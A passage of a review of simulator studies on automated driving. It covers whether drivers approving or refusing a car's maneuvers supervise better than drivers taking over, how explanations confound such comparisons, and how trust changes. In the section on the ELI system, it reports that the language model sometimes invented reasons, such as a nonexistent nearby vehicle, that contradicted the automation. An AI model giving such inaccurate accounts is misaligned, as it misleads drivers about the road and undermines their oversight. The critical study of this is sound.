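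| What happened | Click (16 drivers) | Hold (16 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver waited for the car to pass | 4 | 4 |
| Driver approved too early but always canceled in time | 1 | 3 |
| System had to cancel at least once | 11 (68.75%) | 9 (56.25%) |

How often the system had to step in did not differ significantly between click and hold. In total, drivers approved too early 35 times. They canceled 8 of these maneuvers themselves, and the system canceled the other 27. The system had to step in twice for seven drivers, because they approved again while there was still oncoming traffic.

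Walch and colleagues consider approval feasible, partly because driver and system complemented each other. Drivers tended to cancel the maneuver when the oncoming car was still far off, and the system did so when it was close. But the driver was involved because the car could not see past the vehicle ahead, and the car ended up correcting most of the driver's mistakes. A real car might not do as well, because these corrections relied on simulated sensors that detected the oncoming car every time, on average 75 meters (1.6 seconds) away and in one case less than half a meter away.

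Time pressure can't explain the early approvals, although it does explain some bad takeovers. A driver taking over has a deadline, but here the car would have followed the slower vehicle for as long as necessary. Drivers who have been doing something else need roughly seven or eight seconds to become aware of hazards, and these drivers could have taken that long.

### Why so many approved too early

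Walch and colleagues point to the short following distance, which they chose to provoke mistakes. At 18 meters, the vehicle ahead hid much of the oncoming lane, and several participants complained about it. The eye-tracking data are consistent with this explanation. After the question appeared, drivers looked mostly ahead, which could mean at the back of the slower vehicle or at the road beyond it. When the system had to cancel the maneuver, the oncoming car had typically been less than 90 meters away at the moment of approval, and would have been hard to miss with an open view. Still, the blocked view doesn't explain why drivers who couldn't tell whether the road was clear approved the maneuver anyway.

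The researchers also suspect that some drivers were testing the system. One participant said she had tried approving and canceling to get a better look at the oncoming lane. Others may have noticed that the car prevented collisions and kept pressing the button until the car accepted. That would be consistent with seven drivers needing two rescues, and it would be fairly sensible in a simulator. Another participant, after two rescues, admitted that "one clicks too thoughtless on the overtake button".

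The 12 earlier approvals probably affected the result too. Each time, approving was correct because the oncoming lane was empty. The researchers expected this to make drivers less attentive, so the result comes from drivers whom the experiment had taught to approve. Owners of a system that nearly always proposes safe maneuvers could learn the same habit, but on a busy country road they would presumably meet an oncoming car more often than once in 13 requests.

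The experiment also lacks a takeover condition. Participants overtook three slower vehicles by hand at the start to get used to the simulator, but none of them faced the surprise car while steering. Some might have pulled out in front of it even when steering themselves. The study therefore shows that drivers can approve a dangerous maneuver, but it does not show that approval leads to this error more often than a takeover does.

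When the oncoming car was there, only 6 of the 27 drivers with usable data looked in the rear mirror before approving the maneuver. Walch and colleagues conclude that oncoming traffic made people neglect the traffic behind, but they compared a single trial with each driver's average over the earlier ones. That average was typically only 0.065 seconds, shorter than any glance the eye tracker counted, so it must come from averaging occasional glances with trials that had none. A driver who glances in the mirror once in six trials will usually show no glance in any given trial. It is safer to conclude that drivers seldom checked behind them, with or without oncoming traffic.

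### Is holding a button safer than tapping it?

The researchers recommend the hold version because drivers canceled faster with it. The median time to cancel was 0.12 seconds for drivers who lifted a finger and 2.04 seconds for those who had to tap again. At the closing speed in this experiment, the gap shrinks by about 90 meters in that extra time.

This advantage rests on five cancellations with the hold version and three with the click version, and the hold figures look suspicious. At least three of the five drivers let go within 0.12 seconds of pressing, which is too fast to be a response to something they saw after pressing. Walch and colleagues discarded four other quick releases, averaging 0.15 seconds, because there was no oncoming car and the touchscreen had probably lost contact with the finger. The same fault could have produced some of the cancellations they kept. One driver reported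 lifting his finger by reflex when the oncoming car startled him, so the advantage may still be real, but it needs to be tested with a reliable button and more drivers.

### When drivers do say no

Drivers' judgment looks better in an earlier Ulm experiment. In *Towards Cooperative Driving*, Walch, Sieber and colleagues (2016) had 32 people, mostly students, watch movie trailers while a simulated car drove itself along a rural road at 80 km/h. A broken-down car then blocked the lane just after a side road. The screen offered the options of turning right or taking over, and sometimes also passing on the left. If the driver ignored the options, the car issued a takeover request, and if that failed, it stopped behind the obstacle.

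In a third of the trials, a sign showed that the side road was closed and none of the car's proposals was allowed, so the driver had to take over. Drivers still chose a proposal in 19 of these 128 trials (15%). Ten people made these mistakes. Three of them had misunderstood the sign, which accounts for five of the 19 mistakes. In the 256 trials where a proposal was feasible, drivers accepted one in 238 (93%).

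Drivers turned down 85% of the bad proposals in the 2016 experiment, while only a quarter of drivers in the 2019 experiment waited for the oncoming car. Almost everything about the task made refusal easier in 2016. The broken-down car came into view 300 meters before the first alert. Drivers then had 18 seconds and usually took ten or eleven to answer, partly because the car read the question aloud. The researchers had told them that some proposals might break traffic rules, and offered vouchers for the best performance, which included committing few violations. A third of the trials contained only bad proposals, so drivers had regular practice in refusing. In both experiments the driver's role was to approve or refuse, so the role alone can't explain such different results.

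Many participants in the 2016 study said they had looked at the situation before choosing, but the researchers did not record their eye movements. The participants' mistakes are better evidence than these statements, and suggest that most had at least read the sign.

In a simulator study with 28 drivers, Woide, Colley and colleagues (2022) found that drivers rejected an overtaking maneuver less often when they could verify the information the system gave them. Fewer rejections are an improvement only when the maneuver is safe, so a study of oversight would also need maneuvers that drivers should reject.

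### How much do drivers want to do?

*Bridging system limits with human–machine-cooperation* (Brand, Baumann and Schmitz, 2024) compared pressing a button, the least a driver can contribute, with three more demanding ways of helping a car that has stopped. The 36 participants, 45 years old on average, had all taken part in simulator studies before. A Level 4 car drove them through a simulated city while they played games on a tablet. It stopped five times because it couldn't interpret what someone else was doing. For instance, a pedestrian at a crossing waved the car on, and a cyclist with right of way stopped to look at her phone.

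With the single button, the driver judged the situation and pressed once, and the car then carried out the maneuver. With the hold switch, a converted handbrake button, the car crept forward at 15 km/h for as long as the driver held it. With the lever, a converted gear selector, the driver controlled the speed up to 30 km/h while the car steered. In the manual version, the driver took over completely. Every driver tried all four versions and rated them from 0 to 15.

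| | Single button | Hold switch | Speed lever | Manual driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience (median) | 14 | 14 | 12.5 | 11 |
| Disruption (median) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Mental demand (mean) | 6.2 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| Feeling of safety (median) | 12.5 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Trust in the system (median) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ranked first | 11 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Ranked last | 10 | 4 | 9 | 13 |

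Manual driving was significantly less convenient and more mentally demanding than the single button or the hold switch, and significantly more disruptive than all three alternatives. Feelings of safety and trust did not differ significantly. Almost as many participants ranked the single button last as first, and eight complained that it gave them no control. Only four ranked the hold switch last, so it may be the better compromise.

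When participants chose a method for each scene separately, they tended to want more control where they thought something unexpected might happen. They cited an unsafe situation 27 times as the reason for switching to manual driving. At the pedestrian crossing, which they considered safe, more than twice as many people switched to a method that involved them less as to one that involved them more.

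Brand and colleagues' ratings measure what people liked, not how well they checked the road. The car was standing still, no situation was urgent and no hazard appeared, so approving was always the right answer and the study couldn't test whether drivers would notice a reason to refuse. Drivers who felt safe after pressing one button might also have felt safe just before making the kind of mistake most drivers made in the 2019 overtaking study.

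The four methods differed in more than the driver's role. Each used a different control, the car moved at different speeds, and drivers had to put the tablet away to drive manually. Some participants disliked the lever because it was stiff and imprecise, but that is weak evidence about whether drivers should control the speed. Usability ratings were similar for all four methods, so the hardware probably doesn't explain everything, but a fairer test would use the same control for as many of the roles as possible.

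### Approving with a glance

If drivers approve maneuvers without looking, the car could make looking part of the approval. Walch and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a car could reject an approval when its eye tracker shows that the driver hasn't checked the traffic. In *Shift the gaze* (2026), Illgner, Miličić and Baumann went further and tried to do without the button. They cite a 2023 study by Pichen and colleagues in which drivers monitored the road less when they confirmed a lane change on a touchscreen than when they used a more natural action such as steering.

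The 124 participants, all BMW employees with experience of driver assistance, drove a Level 2 car in a large moving simulator for about 50 minutes. In half of the conditions, drivers had to approve maneuvers at roundabouts, yield signs and traffic lights by pressing the accelerator or a button on the wheel. In the others, the car went ahead once the driver had looked in the necessary directions, such as left and straight ahead at a roundabout, and the road seemed clear. An experimenter watched for these glances and triggered the maneuver by hand, so the study tested the idea without a working detector. If the driver neither looked nor used the accelerator, the car stopped at the line.

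The glance-based version tested oversight by having the car pull out, once at a roundabout and once at a yield sign, when another vehicle had the right of way. Every driver in those groups intervened.

This result is much better than the 2019 overtaking study's, but the test was easier. Participants were supervising a Level 2 car, had no game or memory task, and knew they might have to intervene at any time. The car also misread several traffic lights and had trouble steering on the same trip, so they had good reason to stay alert. More importantly, the two failures used to test drivers happened only after the driver had looked where the other vehicle was coming from, so the test could not detect a driver who hadn't looked. Drivers who approved with a button never encountered these failures, so the study can't show that glances work better than buttons.

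A glance is also an ambiguous sign of consent, because a driver whose look to the left at a roundabout counts toward approval may see a reason to wait. Illgner and colleagues propose a more specific signal, a shift of gaze from the crossing traffic to the path the car is about to take. Among the 54 participants with eye data, this shift usually accompanied the start of a maneuver they wanted, with the share of drivers looking along the path rising by about 6.5 percentage points per second. At the roundabout where the car wrongly pulled out, that share fell at about the same rate.

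The researchers measured drivers' gaze from four seconds before the car got its signal to go until four seconds after. Some drivers may have looked away from the path only because the car had started moving toward a hazard, and by then a refusal would come too late. A working system would have to recognize an individual driver's intention from their eyes before the car moves, without relying on a group average, and nobody has yet tested this.

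The experiment also varied the effect of braking. For some participants, braking switched the automation off, as it does in most cars today, and for others the automation stayed on. With glance-based approval, drivers braked in 25% of potentially hazardous situations when the automation stayed on, compared with 13% when it switched off. In these situations, such as when pedestrians stood beside a crosswalk, slowing down was advisable but turned out to be unnecessary because nobody stepped out. Whether the extra braking counts as better oversight or as needless intervention depends on how often people step out in similar situations on real streets.

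## Does cooperation help, or the extra information that comes with it?

Most cooperative interfaces give drivers more information than the takeover request that researchers compare them with. A question such as "There's a van in our lane, shall I pass it?" explains the problem and the car's plan, while an alarm does neither. This extra information is a confound, because if drivers do better with the question, the reason may be the information rather than the shared decision.

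The worry is realistic, because information can help drivers even when their role doesn't change. According to *PADA-AD Test*, which describes a standardized test of takeover performance, several studies found that adding information to a takeover request can raise drivers' situation awareness and help them respond.

### A car that negotiates

Vasquez, Negroni and colleagues (2026), in *ELI*, compared takeover requests with a car that discusses its maneuvers aloud. The 28 participants, aged 18 to 46, came from a university community in Puerto Rico. Each took two drives in a moving simulator, one with nonverbal takeover requests and one with the conversational system, ELI. One route ran through a city and the other along a highway and into a suburb. The drivers were split into four groups of seven to balance the order of the two systems and their pairing with the routes.

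Each route had three difficult situations. In the city, for example, a stopped vehicle hid a fire truck in a roundabout from the car's sensors. On the suburban route, drivers met an obstruction, a broken-down vehicle and a pedestrian who crossed without the right of way.

With ELI, either the car or the driver can propose a maneuver. When the car proposes one, a large language model turns traffic data into a spoken explanation. The driver can agree, object, ask for something else or report a hazard. The software transcribes the reply, and the language model sorts it into a fixed set of commands and reports. The automation then checks whether the request is safe and decides what to do, so the language model never controls the car directly. After two rounds of disagreement, the driver can use a tablet to force a decision. The tablet also shows the obstacles the car has detected, its planned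 path and a transcript of the conversation.

If the driver says nothing, the car goes ahead, as in the veto version that Muslim and colleagues tested. The time for objecting depends on how soon the car must act. Vasquez and colleagues calculate urgency from the time left before the car reaches a stop line or similar control, the end of its lane or the end of its planned path, whichever comes first. For times between two and seven seconds:

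urgency = 1 − (time left − 2) ÷ 5

The car decides alone when urgency reaches 0.9, which happens when 2.5 seconds remain. If the lane ends in 6.5 seconds, the driver has four seconds to object. In the experiment, the confirmation windows lasted three, four or five seconds.

The two drives differed in much more than the driver's role. ELI users heard explanations, talked to the car and could leave the maneuver to it. They had also practiced with ELI for five minutes beforehand, while the paper describes no practice with takeover requests.

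### Who made the decisions?

Vasquez and colleagues analyzed 569 negotiations, about half of them over lane changes and half over merging at intersections.

| | Lane changes | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| Window expired and the car decided | 70.9% | 58.1% |
| Driver settled the matter | 29.1% | 41.9% |
| Median reply time | 0.28 s | 0.23 s |
| Mean reply time | 0.94 s | 1.03 s |

Altogether, 367 windows expired. Some of the silent drivers may have checked the road and been happy with the plan, while others may not have been listening or known they had a decision to make. The car spoke only 214 times in all 28 drives, so unless one message covered several windows, at least 153 expired without a spoken message.

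The replies are also puzzling because they typically came in under 0.3 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to listen to a proposal, look at the next lane, judge the gap and answer. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers took about half a second just to look up from what they were doing. If the clock started only when the car had finished speaking, drivers could have decided while listening. They may also have answered before the explanation ended, or have been making a request of their own. The means are much longer than the medians, so a minority of drivers took a second or more. But a typical reply time this short can't show that the driver considered the road after hearing the whole proposal.

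Vasquez and colleagues take the fast replies as a sign that the interaction worked well. They also report a median of 1.1 seconds for a "full conversation cycle", but this matches the time the software took to process drivers' speech, which excludes the time drivers spent deciding.

### Were the drivers more engaged?

Drivers spoke to the car about 18 times per drive, and the software classified 62% of what they said as relevant to driving. The study recorded speech, heart activity and skin conductance but not gaze, so it doesn't show whether drivers also watched the road more.

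Skin conductance, which rises with sweating and is a sign of arousal, was higher with ELI, clearly so toward the end of the suburban route but only slightly in the city. On both routes, the interval between heartbeats also varied less from one beat to the next with ELI, which tends to happen under stress or mental effort.

Vasquez and colleagues interpret the higher arousal as engagement, and the falling arousal in the takeover drives as a sign that drivers had disengaged. But stress would produce the same readings, and one participant reported feeling insecure because ELI's questions came too late for the situation. Talking is another possible cause, since it changes breathing, which affects the heartbeat.

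According to the paper's abstract, ELI also prevented the abrupt spikes in arousal typical of takeover requests. The measurements are poorly suited to detecting such spikes because the researchers calculated each value over 60 seconds, which would blur a reaction lasting a few seconds. The curves they describe for the takeover drives also mostly decline.

Conversation could also keep drivers alert without giving them a say in the driving. *Awaking the disengaged*, a 2025 study by Xiaolu Bai and Jing Feng announced by North Carolina State University, tested occasional spoken prompts that drivers of partially automated cars had to answer. The drivers remained supervisors throughout. If answering questions itself keeps people attentive, a car could ask them about the traffic and still use an ordinary takeover request.

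### Did they understand and trust the car more?

After both drives, participants rated each system on four statements. The table gives the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning a better opinion.

| | ELI | Takeover requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the system's state | 5.64 | 5.43 | 0.396 |
| Consistency and predictability | 4.93 | 4.11 | 0.022 |
| Logical interpretation of traffic | 5.39 | 4.96 | 0.242 |
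| Following its indications and limits | 5.43 | 4.82 | 0.101 |

All four averages favored ELI, but only predictability differed significantly. With four independent tests and no real differences, at least one would be significant about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185). A standard correction for four tests requires a p-value below 0.0125, which this result doesn't meet. Practice could also explain the difference in predictability, because people tend to find a system more predictable once they have tried it.

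The abstract reports that ELI improved drivers' understanding of the vehicle's state, but the rating for this showed the smallest difference of the four. None of the statements tested what drivers knew about the surrounding traffic. The hidden fire truck would have been a good test of this, because only the driver could supply what the sensors had missed. Nobody crashed on the city route, but the paper doesn't report separately how many drivers noticed the truck or stopped the car from entering the roundabout.

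The evidence on trust is just as indirect. Vasquez and colleagues treat the four ratings as aspects of trust and conclude from written comments that trust did not become excessive. Many comments support this conclusion, and some participants said they would keep watching the road. But one participant would trust ELI more "even at stop signs and if I'm sleepy". Another trusted it partly because it "needs approval before actually making decisions", when in fact it would proceed if the driver stayed silent.

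The explanations were not always true. In 17 of the car's 214 spoken messages, the language model contradicted the automation or added something the automation had not reported. Most often, it invented a reason why a lane change was unavailable, such as a nearby vehicle. Drivers may find an invented reason more convincing than no reason, so they could become more confident in the car but less accurate about what is on the road.

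### Fewer takeovers, fewer lane departures

Safety results were better with ELI, but drivers also steered by hand much more often in the takeover drives, which may explain some of the difference. On the city route, cars left their lane four times as often with takeover requests as with ELI. On the suburban route, ELI users had four collisions and the others had six.

| | ELI | Takeover requests |
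|---|---|---|
| City route: manual takeovers | 3 | 28 |
| City route: drivers who took control | 2 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| City route: collisions | 0 | 0 |
| Suburban route: manual takeovers | 16 | 34 |
| Suburban route: drivers who took control | 7 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Suburban route: collisions | 4 | 6 |

In the city, drivers took control about nine times as often with takeover requests as with ELI, but left their lane only four times as often. If most lane departures happened during manual driving, ELI reduced them mainly by leaving the steering to the automation. This is an advantage of the cooperative role where the automation steers well, but it doesn't show that conversation improved anyone's driving.

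All four collisions with ELI happened after drivers had taken manual control. Two drivers took over mid-turn, and two took over while joining the highway and then hit a roadside obstacle. Vasquez and colleagues point out that the automation itself avoided every collision in these drives. However, ELI was supposed to keep drivers ready to take over, and these drivers were not. On the suburban route, ELI users had four collisions in 16 manual takeovers (25%), compared with at most six in 34 (18%) for the takeover group. The numbers are too small to show that ELI made takeovers more dangerous, but there is no sign that it made them safer.

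Drivers made many of these takeovers for reasons other than danger. The car sometimes waited at stop signs longer than drivers thought necessary, and some took control out of impatience. Telling the car to go might have been enough, but they preferred to drive.

ELI users also changed lanes earlier, which left more distance to obstacles. Since most lane-change windows expired without a decision from the driver, the automation alone may have produced much of this benefit. To find out, researchers would need a third drive in which the car changes lanes without prompting the driver.

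### Changing the message but not the job

*Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019) measures the effect of information more directly, by varying it while every driver keeps the same role. The study tested 30 drivers, with an average age of 26, in a static simulator at the University of Michigan. The car drove itself along a highway at 70 mph while participants searched a touchscreen for the letter Q among Os. On each of three ten-minute drives, they passed four stopped vehicles and had to take over to get around the two or three that blocked their lane.

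On one drive, drivers received no message warning of the stopped vehicles. On another, a voice announced "Stopped vehicle ahead" five seconds before the car would reach one. On the remaining drive, this announcement came 6.5 seconds ahead, followed at five seconds by the instruction "Take control now" if the vehicle was in the driver's lane or "No action needed" if it wasn't.

| | No message | Announcement | Announcement and instruction |
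|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Self-rated trust | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Share of time looking at the road | 18% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Time until the driver took control | 9.1 s | 8.0 s | 9.9 s |
| Distance left when changing lanes | 97 m | 130 m | 85 m |

Both kinds of message significantly raised trust, by about 10% or more, although drivers had no more influence over what the car did. Ratings of understanding rose only with the instruction. Overall awareness scores were also higher with the instruction, but they don't match the results of applying the paper's formula to its component scores. A cooperative interface that gave similar information could therefore produce higher ratings even if sharing the decision had no effect.

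The drivers' behavior is less encouraging, because they looked at the road about a third less with either message than without one. Yet those who heard the instruction felt that they understood the situation better. The times in the table start when the stopped vehicle came into view, about 14 seconds ahead. Drivers who expected only an announcement took control, on average, a second before they would have heard it, so they must often have spotted the vehicle themselves. Drivers who expected an instruction took control about 0.9 seconds after it came, so they seem to have waited for it.

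Petersen and colleagues count the longer wait as a sign of trust, and it left people more time for the letter search, which earned them points toward a cash bonus. But at 70 mph, a car covers 130 meters in 4.2 seconds and 85 meters in only 2.7. The road had no other moving traffic. On a busier road, a driver who waited for the instruction would have had to find a gap in the next lane in those 2.7 seconds.

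This experiment has confounds too. The drive without messages had no takeover request either, so comparing it with the other two combines the effect of an alert with the effect of an explanation. The full message also started 1.5 seconds earlier than the short one. Isolating the effect of the wording would require a version with the same instruction and no head start.

### Whether the explanation is true

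*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) varied both the accuracy of the information and how drivers received it. The 30 participants, whose average age was 25, took two seven-minute drives in a simulator with a small humanoid robot beside them. On the first drive, the robot announced each event and immediately explained it. On the second, a different robot only announced events, and drivers could ask for more information. Half of the participants heard only accurate information, while a third of what the others heard was wrong.

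The drivers' job was always to take over on request, though they could refuse. Those who heard only accurate information took over 1.54 seconds after the request, and those who heard some false information took 2.45 seconds. Whether the explanation came at once or on demand made no significant difference to this time. Taylor and colleagues suggest that drivers with an unreliable robot took longer because they checked its statements against the road. If so, the slower takeovers partly reflected good oversight, although a delay of 0.9 seconds could be dangerous in an emergency.

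Neither the robot's accuracy nor its way of explaining significantly affected scores on the trust questionnaire. Drivers given false information refused more requests, but only on the second drive. By then they had already heard several false statements and may have learned to doubt the robot. Drivers also refused only nine of 240 requests in the whole experiment, and the drive with full explanations always came first. These data are not enough to support Taylor and colleagues' conclusion that full explanations had led people to trust an inaccurate robot too much. Nine of the 30 participants never asked for more information, so some people will go without an explanation if they have to request it.

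The difference in takeover time is the most important result for the comparison with ELI. Changing only the content of a message changed takeover time by almost a second, as large as many differences that researchers might attribute to the driver's role.

### Information can also prevent takeovers

The large drop in manual takeovers with ELI may come from cooperation, since drivers who can talk to the car have less reason to grab the wheel, but the extra information they receive could also explain it. *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026), a study of takeovers in complex urban traffic, found that drivers switched the automation off less often when the vehicle shared its situation awareness with them, and that this did not delay their responses to takeover requests. A driver who can see that the car has detected a cyclist has less reason to intervene, whether or not the car asks for permission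 to pass.

But more information does not always increase trust. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with mixed results. In one, a simple humanlike symbol showing the car's uncertainty raised both awareness and trust. In another, by Helldin and colleagues, abstract bars showing uncertainty led drivers to take control sooner but trust the car less. In a third, highlighting objects on the road improved awareness without changing trust. Displaying the car's planned path has increased trust, and ELI's tablet also displayed the planned path.

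The type of information therefore matters as well as the amount. Drivers have a reason to doubt the car when it displays its uncertainty, whereas a smooth line along the road makes the car's path look certain.

### Four conditions instead of two

To separate the effect of the driver's role from the effect of the information, researchers need to test each role with each kind of message. At the stopped van, half of the drivers would have to take over, and half would approve or refuse an overtaking maneuver. In each half, some drivers would hear only the request, and the others would also hear "Stopped van ahead, oncoming lane not visible."

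In an invented example, a truck is approaching and researchers record how many drivers wait for it to pass. 40% wait after a takeover request alone, and 70% wait after an approval question with an explanation. Each row shows what we would see if one account of the difference were correct.

| Why more drivers wait | Takeover, bare request | Takeover, explained | Approval, bare request | Approval, explained |
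|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the information helps | 40% | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| Only the role helps | 40% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Each adds half | 40% | 55% | 55% | 70% |
| Only the combination helps | 40% | 40% | 40% | 70% |

The ELI study covers only the two outer columns, which don't change from row to row. The accounts differ only in the inner columns. In the last row, for example, the explanation adds 30 percentage points for drivers who approve and nothing for those who take over. This difference is a statistical interaction, which a comparison of two conditions can't detect.

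An explanation could even make approval questions less effective. Drivers in Petersen's experiment looked at the road less when they had messages to rely on, so perhaps 80% would wait after an approval question with no explanation and only 70% after one with an explanation. The explained question would still beat an unexplained takeover request by 30 points, and researchers who tested only those two conditions would recommend it.

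Drivers can infer from "Would you like to overtake?" that something is in the way, so they should be able to infer this from the bare takeover request too, perhaps through the words "Take over to overtake." All messages should start at the same moment and last equally long, and all drivers should get the same practice. All drivers should reply in the same way, because talking may itself keep people alert. The car should stay behind the van until the driver acts, so that nobody passes it by default.

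Researchers would also need a measure that is comparable across both roles. They could freeze the simulation just before the driver acts and ask about the oncoming lane, which would work in all four conditions. Takeover time and reply time aren't comparable because they end with different actions.

Each condition also needs its own group, so that the truck always comes as a surprise. With 28 participants, each group would have seven drivers, so one driver would change a group's result by 14 percentage points.

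## How do takeovers and cooperation change trust?

Giving drivers information can raise their trust even when their job stays the same, as Petersen's experiment showed. During a drive, trust tends to grow while nothing goes wrong, fall after a takeover request or a malfunction, and recover within minutes. It is less clear whether cooperation raises trust, and few experiments can show whether drivers trusted the car too much or too little.

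### Asking drivers and watching them

Most researchers measure trust with a questionnaire. On a multi-item scale, drivers rate several statements, usually from 1 to 7, and the average is their trust score. Using several statements reduces the effect of misreading one and lets researchers check that the answers are consistent. Some scales ask about automated cars in general, while others ask about a particular moment. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) used six statements about a particular moment, such as "I trust the automation in this situation" and "The situation was risky".

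Researchers often have to pause the simulation to give drivers a trust scale. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) instead asked a single question over an intercom, "How much do you trust the system at the moment?", eight times in each 15-minute drive. The answers show when trust changed but not why, since a driver who gives a low rating may doubt the car's steering or may just dislike being on the road in heavy rain.

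In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control* (2017), Schwarz, Brown and colleagues asked drivers about comfort as a rough substitute for trust in a system that was new to them. But a driver may feel comfortable because the car always gives enough warning before a takeover, and still not trust it to get through roadworks alone.

Researchers have to measure reliance through behavior. Eye trackers record how much drivers watch the road, and the simulator records how often they take control without being asked and how soon they give it back. Factors other than trust also affect this behavior. According to Ebinger and colleagues, several studies found that drivers who reported more trust monitored the road less, but others found no such link. Some drivers may look up from the video because it bores them, and some of those who drove with ELI took over because they were impatient.

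### When stated trust and reliance part ways

Ayoub and colleagues had 42 university students in the United States watch computer-generated videos over Zoom of a self-driving car meeting hazards, such as a crossing pedestrian or a broken-down truck. One group began with ten videos in which the car always handled the hazard, and the other with ten in which it always failed. In the next 20 videos, the car succeeded 95%, 80% or 70% of the time. Each participant saw all three success rates, in separate sessions two days apart.

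Each video paused before the car responded, and participants said whether they would like to take over. They then saw what the car did and could change their answer. Their trust ratings quickly came to match the car's accuracy, whether their first ten videos had shown successes or failures. But when deciding whether to take over, participants who had started with successes still agreed with the car significantly more often than those who had started with failures. Two people could therefore give the car the same trust rating but leave different amounts of the driving to it.

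Agreement is an imperfect measure of reliance, because it also depends on how good the car is:

agreement = (videos left to a car that coped + takeovers from a car that failed) ÷ all videos

If the car handles the situation in 16 of 20 videos, someone who never takes over scores 80%, someone who always takes over scores 20%, and someone who foresees every failure scores 100%. If the car handles 19 of the 20, the person who never takes over scores 95% without judging any of the situations. Participants were also not driving, so wrong decisions had no consequences.

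In a simulator, people's stated trust and their behavior changed together. Ebinger and colleagues tested 40 people in Austria, aged 19 to 52, with little or no experience of automated driving. They could watch YouTube on a tablet while the car drove itself along a highway, first in a low-risk drive and then in a high-risk one.

| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
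| Manual takeovers per driver | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

The researchers made the second drive riskier in three ways. It rained heavily, the car drifted slightly toward the lane marking four times, and drivers believed that half their pay depended on how well the drive went, though everyone received the full amount. These changes make the cause of drivers' responses hard to identify. The drifting showed that the car steered worse, so drivers may have responded to its performance rather than the risk. The money gave them a reason to take over even if they trusted the car.

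The low-risk drive always came first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order can't explain the result, because trust normally grows with use and should have been higher on the second drive.

### How trust grows when nothing goes wrong

Two simulator experiments at Ulm University, published in 2019, measured this growth in trust from one maneuver to the next. In the first, 31 people, 24 years old on average, played Tetris on a tablet while a Level 3 car drove along a motorway and overtook slower vehicles. The researchers paused the simulation at seven points in the automated drive to measure trust, and measured it again after each of two takeover requests. Halfway through, the car malfunctioned for 16 of the drivers and overtook normally for the other 15.

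| When drivers rated their trust (1 to 7) | No malfunction | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Before the main drive | 4.88 | 5.04 |
| Before the first takeover request | 5.51 | 5.53 |
| While driving by hand after the request | 5.21 | 5.35 |
| After more automated driving | 5.33 | 5.69 |
| After the malfunction, or an ordinary pass | 5.22 | 5.06 |
| After the next pass | 5.49 | 5.74 |
| At the end of the automated drive | 5.72 | 5.99 |
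| While driving by hand after the second request | 5.12 | 5.80 |
| With the automation back on | 5.02 | 5.50 |

Among drivers who experienced no malfunction, trust rose from 4.88 to 5.72 by the end of the automated drive. In the second experiment, which had no takeover requests, trust in the comparable group rose from 5.66 to 6.22. Both increases were statistically significant.

This growth in trust is greater than the evidence justifies. A car that fails in one pass out of ten would complete seven in a row almost half the time (0.9⁷ = 0.48), so a driver who has seen seven good passes knows little about how often the car fails. The briefing may also have raised trust, because the researchers had told participants that safety was the system's highest priority.

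Drivers differed widely in ways the averages don't show. Schwarz and colleagues asked 20 drivers about their comfort 18 times. Some were comfortable from the start and stayed so, while others started lower and leveled off after a few ratings. A third group slowly became more comfortable throughout the practice drive and both main drives. Age, gender and the order of the drives did not explain who followed which pattern.

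### What a takeover request costs

In the first Ulm experiment, average trust across both groups was 5.52 before the first takeover request, 5.28 while people were driving by hand and 5.52 again after more automated driving. The request briefly lowered trust by about a quarter of a point. Some loss is reasonable, since a driver who expected the car to handle the whole motorway has just learned that it can't, but a car that detects its limits and issues the request in time is working as designed.

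Trust did not recover after the second request. Among drivers who had seen no malfunction, it fell from 5.72 to 5.02, losing most of its gain since the start. The researchers leave open whether repeated requests do lasting damage, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. The researchers took only one more rating once the automation was back on, and they used a longer questionnaire for it, which may have made people more critical. Two earlier experiments described by Ayoub and colleagues also had the opposite result. Hergeth and colleagues found that trust rose from the first takeover request to the eighth, and Gold and colleagues found more trust after a drive with three requests than before it.

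If each takeover request greatly reduced trust, drivers should trust a car less when it makes more requests. Schwarz and colleagues tested this by having 20 drivers use two versions of the automation in a large moving simulator at the University of Iowa. Everyone drove for half an hour with each version, in balanced order, and played a trivia game for a $15 bonus.

| Event | More capable car | Less capable car |
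|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | Copes alone | Request 10 s ahead |
| Missing lane markings | Copes alone | Request 10 s ahead |
| Sharp curve | Copes alone | Request 10 s ahead |
| Slow vehicle ahead | Request 10 s ahead | Request 5 s ahead |
| Highway exit | Request 30 s ahead | Request 30 s ahead |

After each drive, participants rated how comfortable they had felt switching the automation on, riding with it, resuming control and dealing with its failures. None of the four ratings differed significantly between the two cars. Even the more capable car issued two takeover requests, although Ayoub and colleagues summarize the result as showing that drivers who had no requests on their first drive kept their trust when requests came on the second.

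With 20 drivers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The less capable car also gave drivers only half as long to deal with the slow vehicle, but that should have made them less comfortable, so it can't have hidden a loss of comfort caused by the extra requests. A more likely reason for the similar comfort is that both cars always requested help when they needed it. Drivers could be equally comfortable with both and still know that one couldn't handle roadworks.

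After each event, a signal told drivers that the automation was available again, and they switched it back on after 5.3 seconds on average. This measure of reliance might have shown whether drivers were slower to return control to the less capable car, but Schwarz and colleagues give only one average for both cars. They also excluded times longer than 20 seconds as outliers, which may have removed the least trusting drivers.

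### What a malfunction costs

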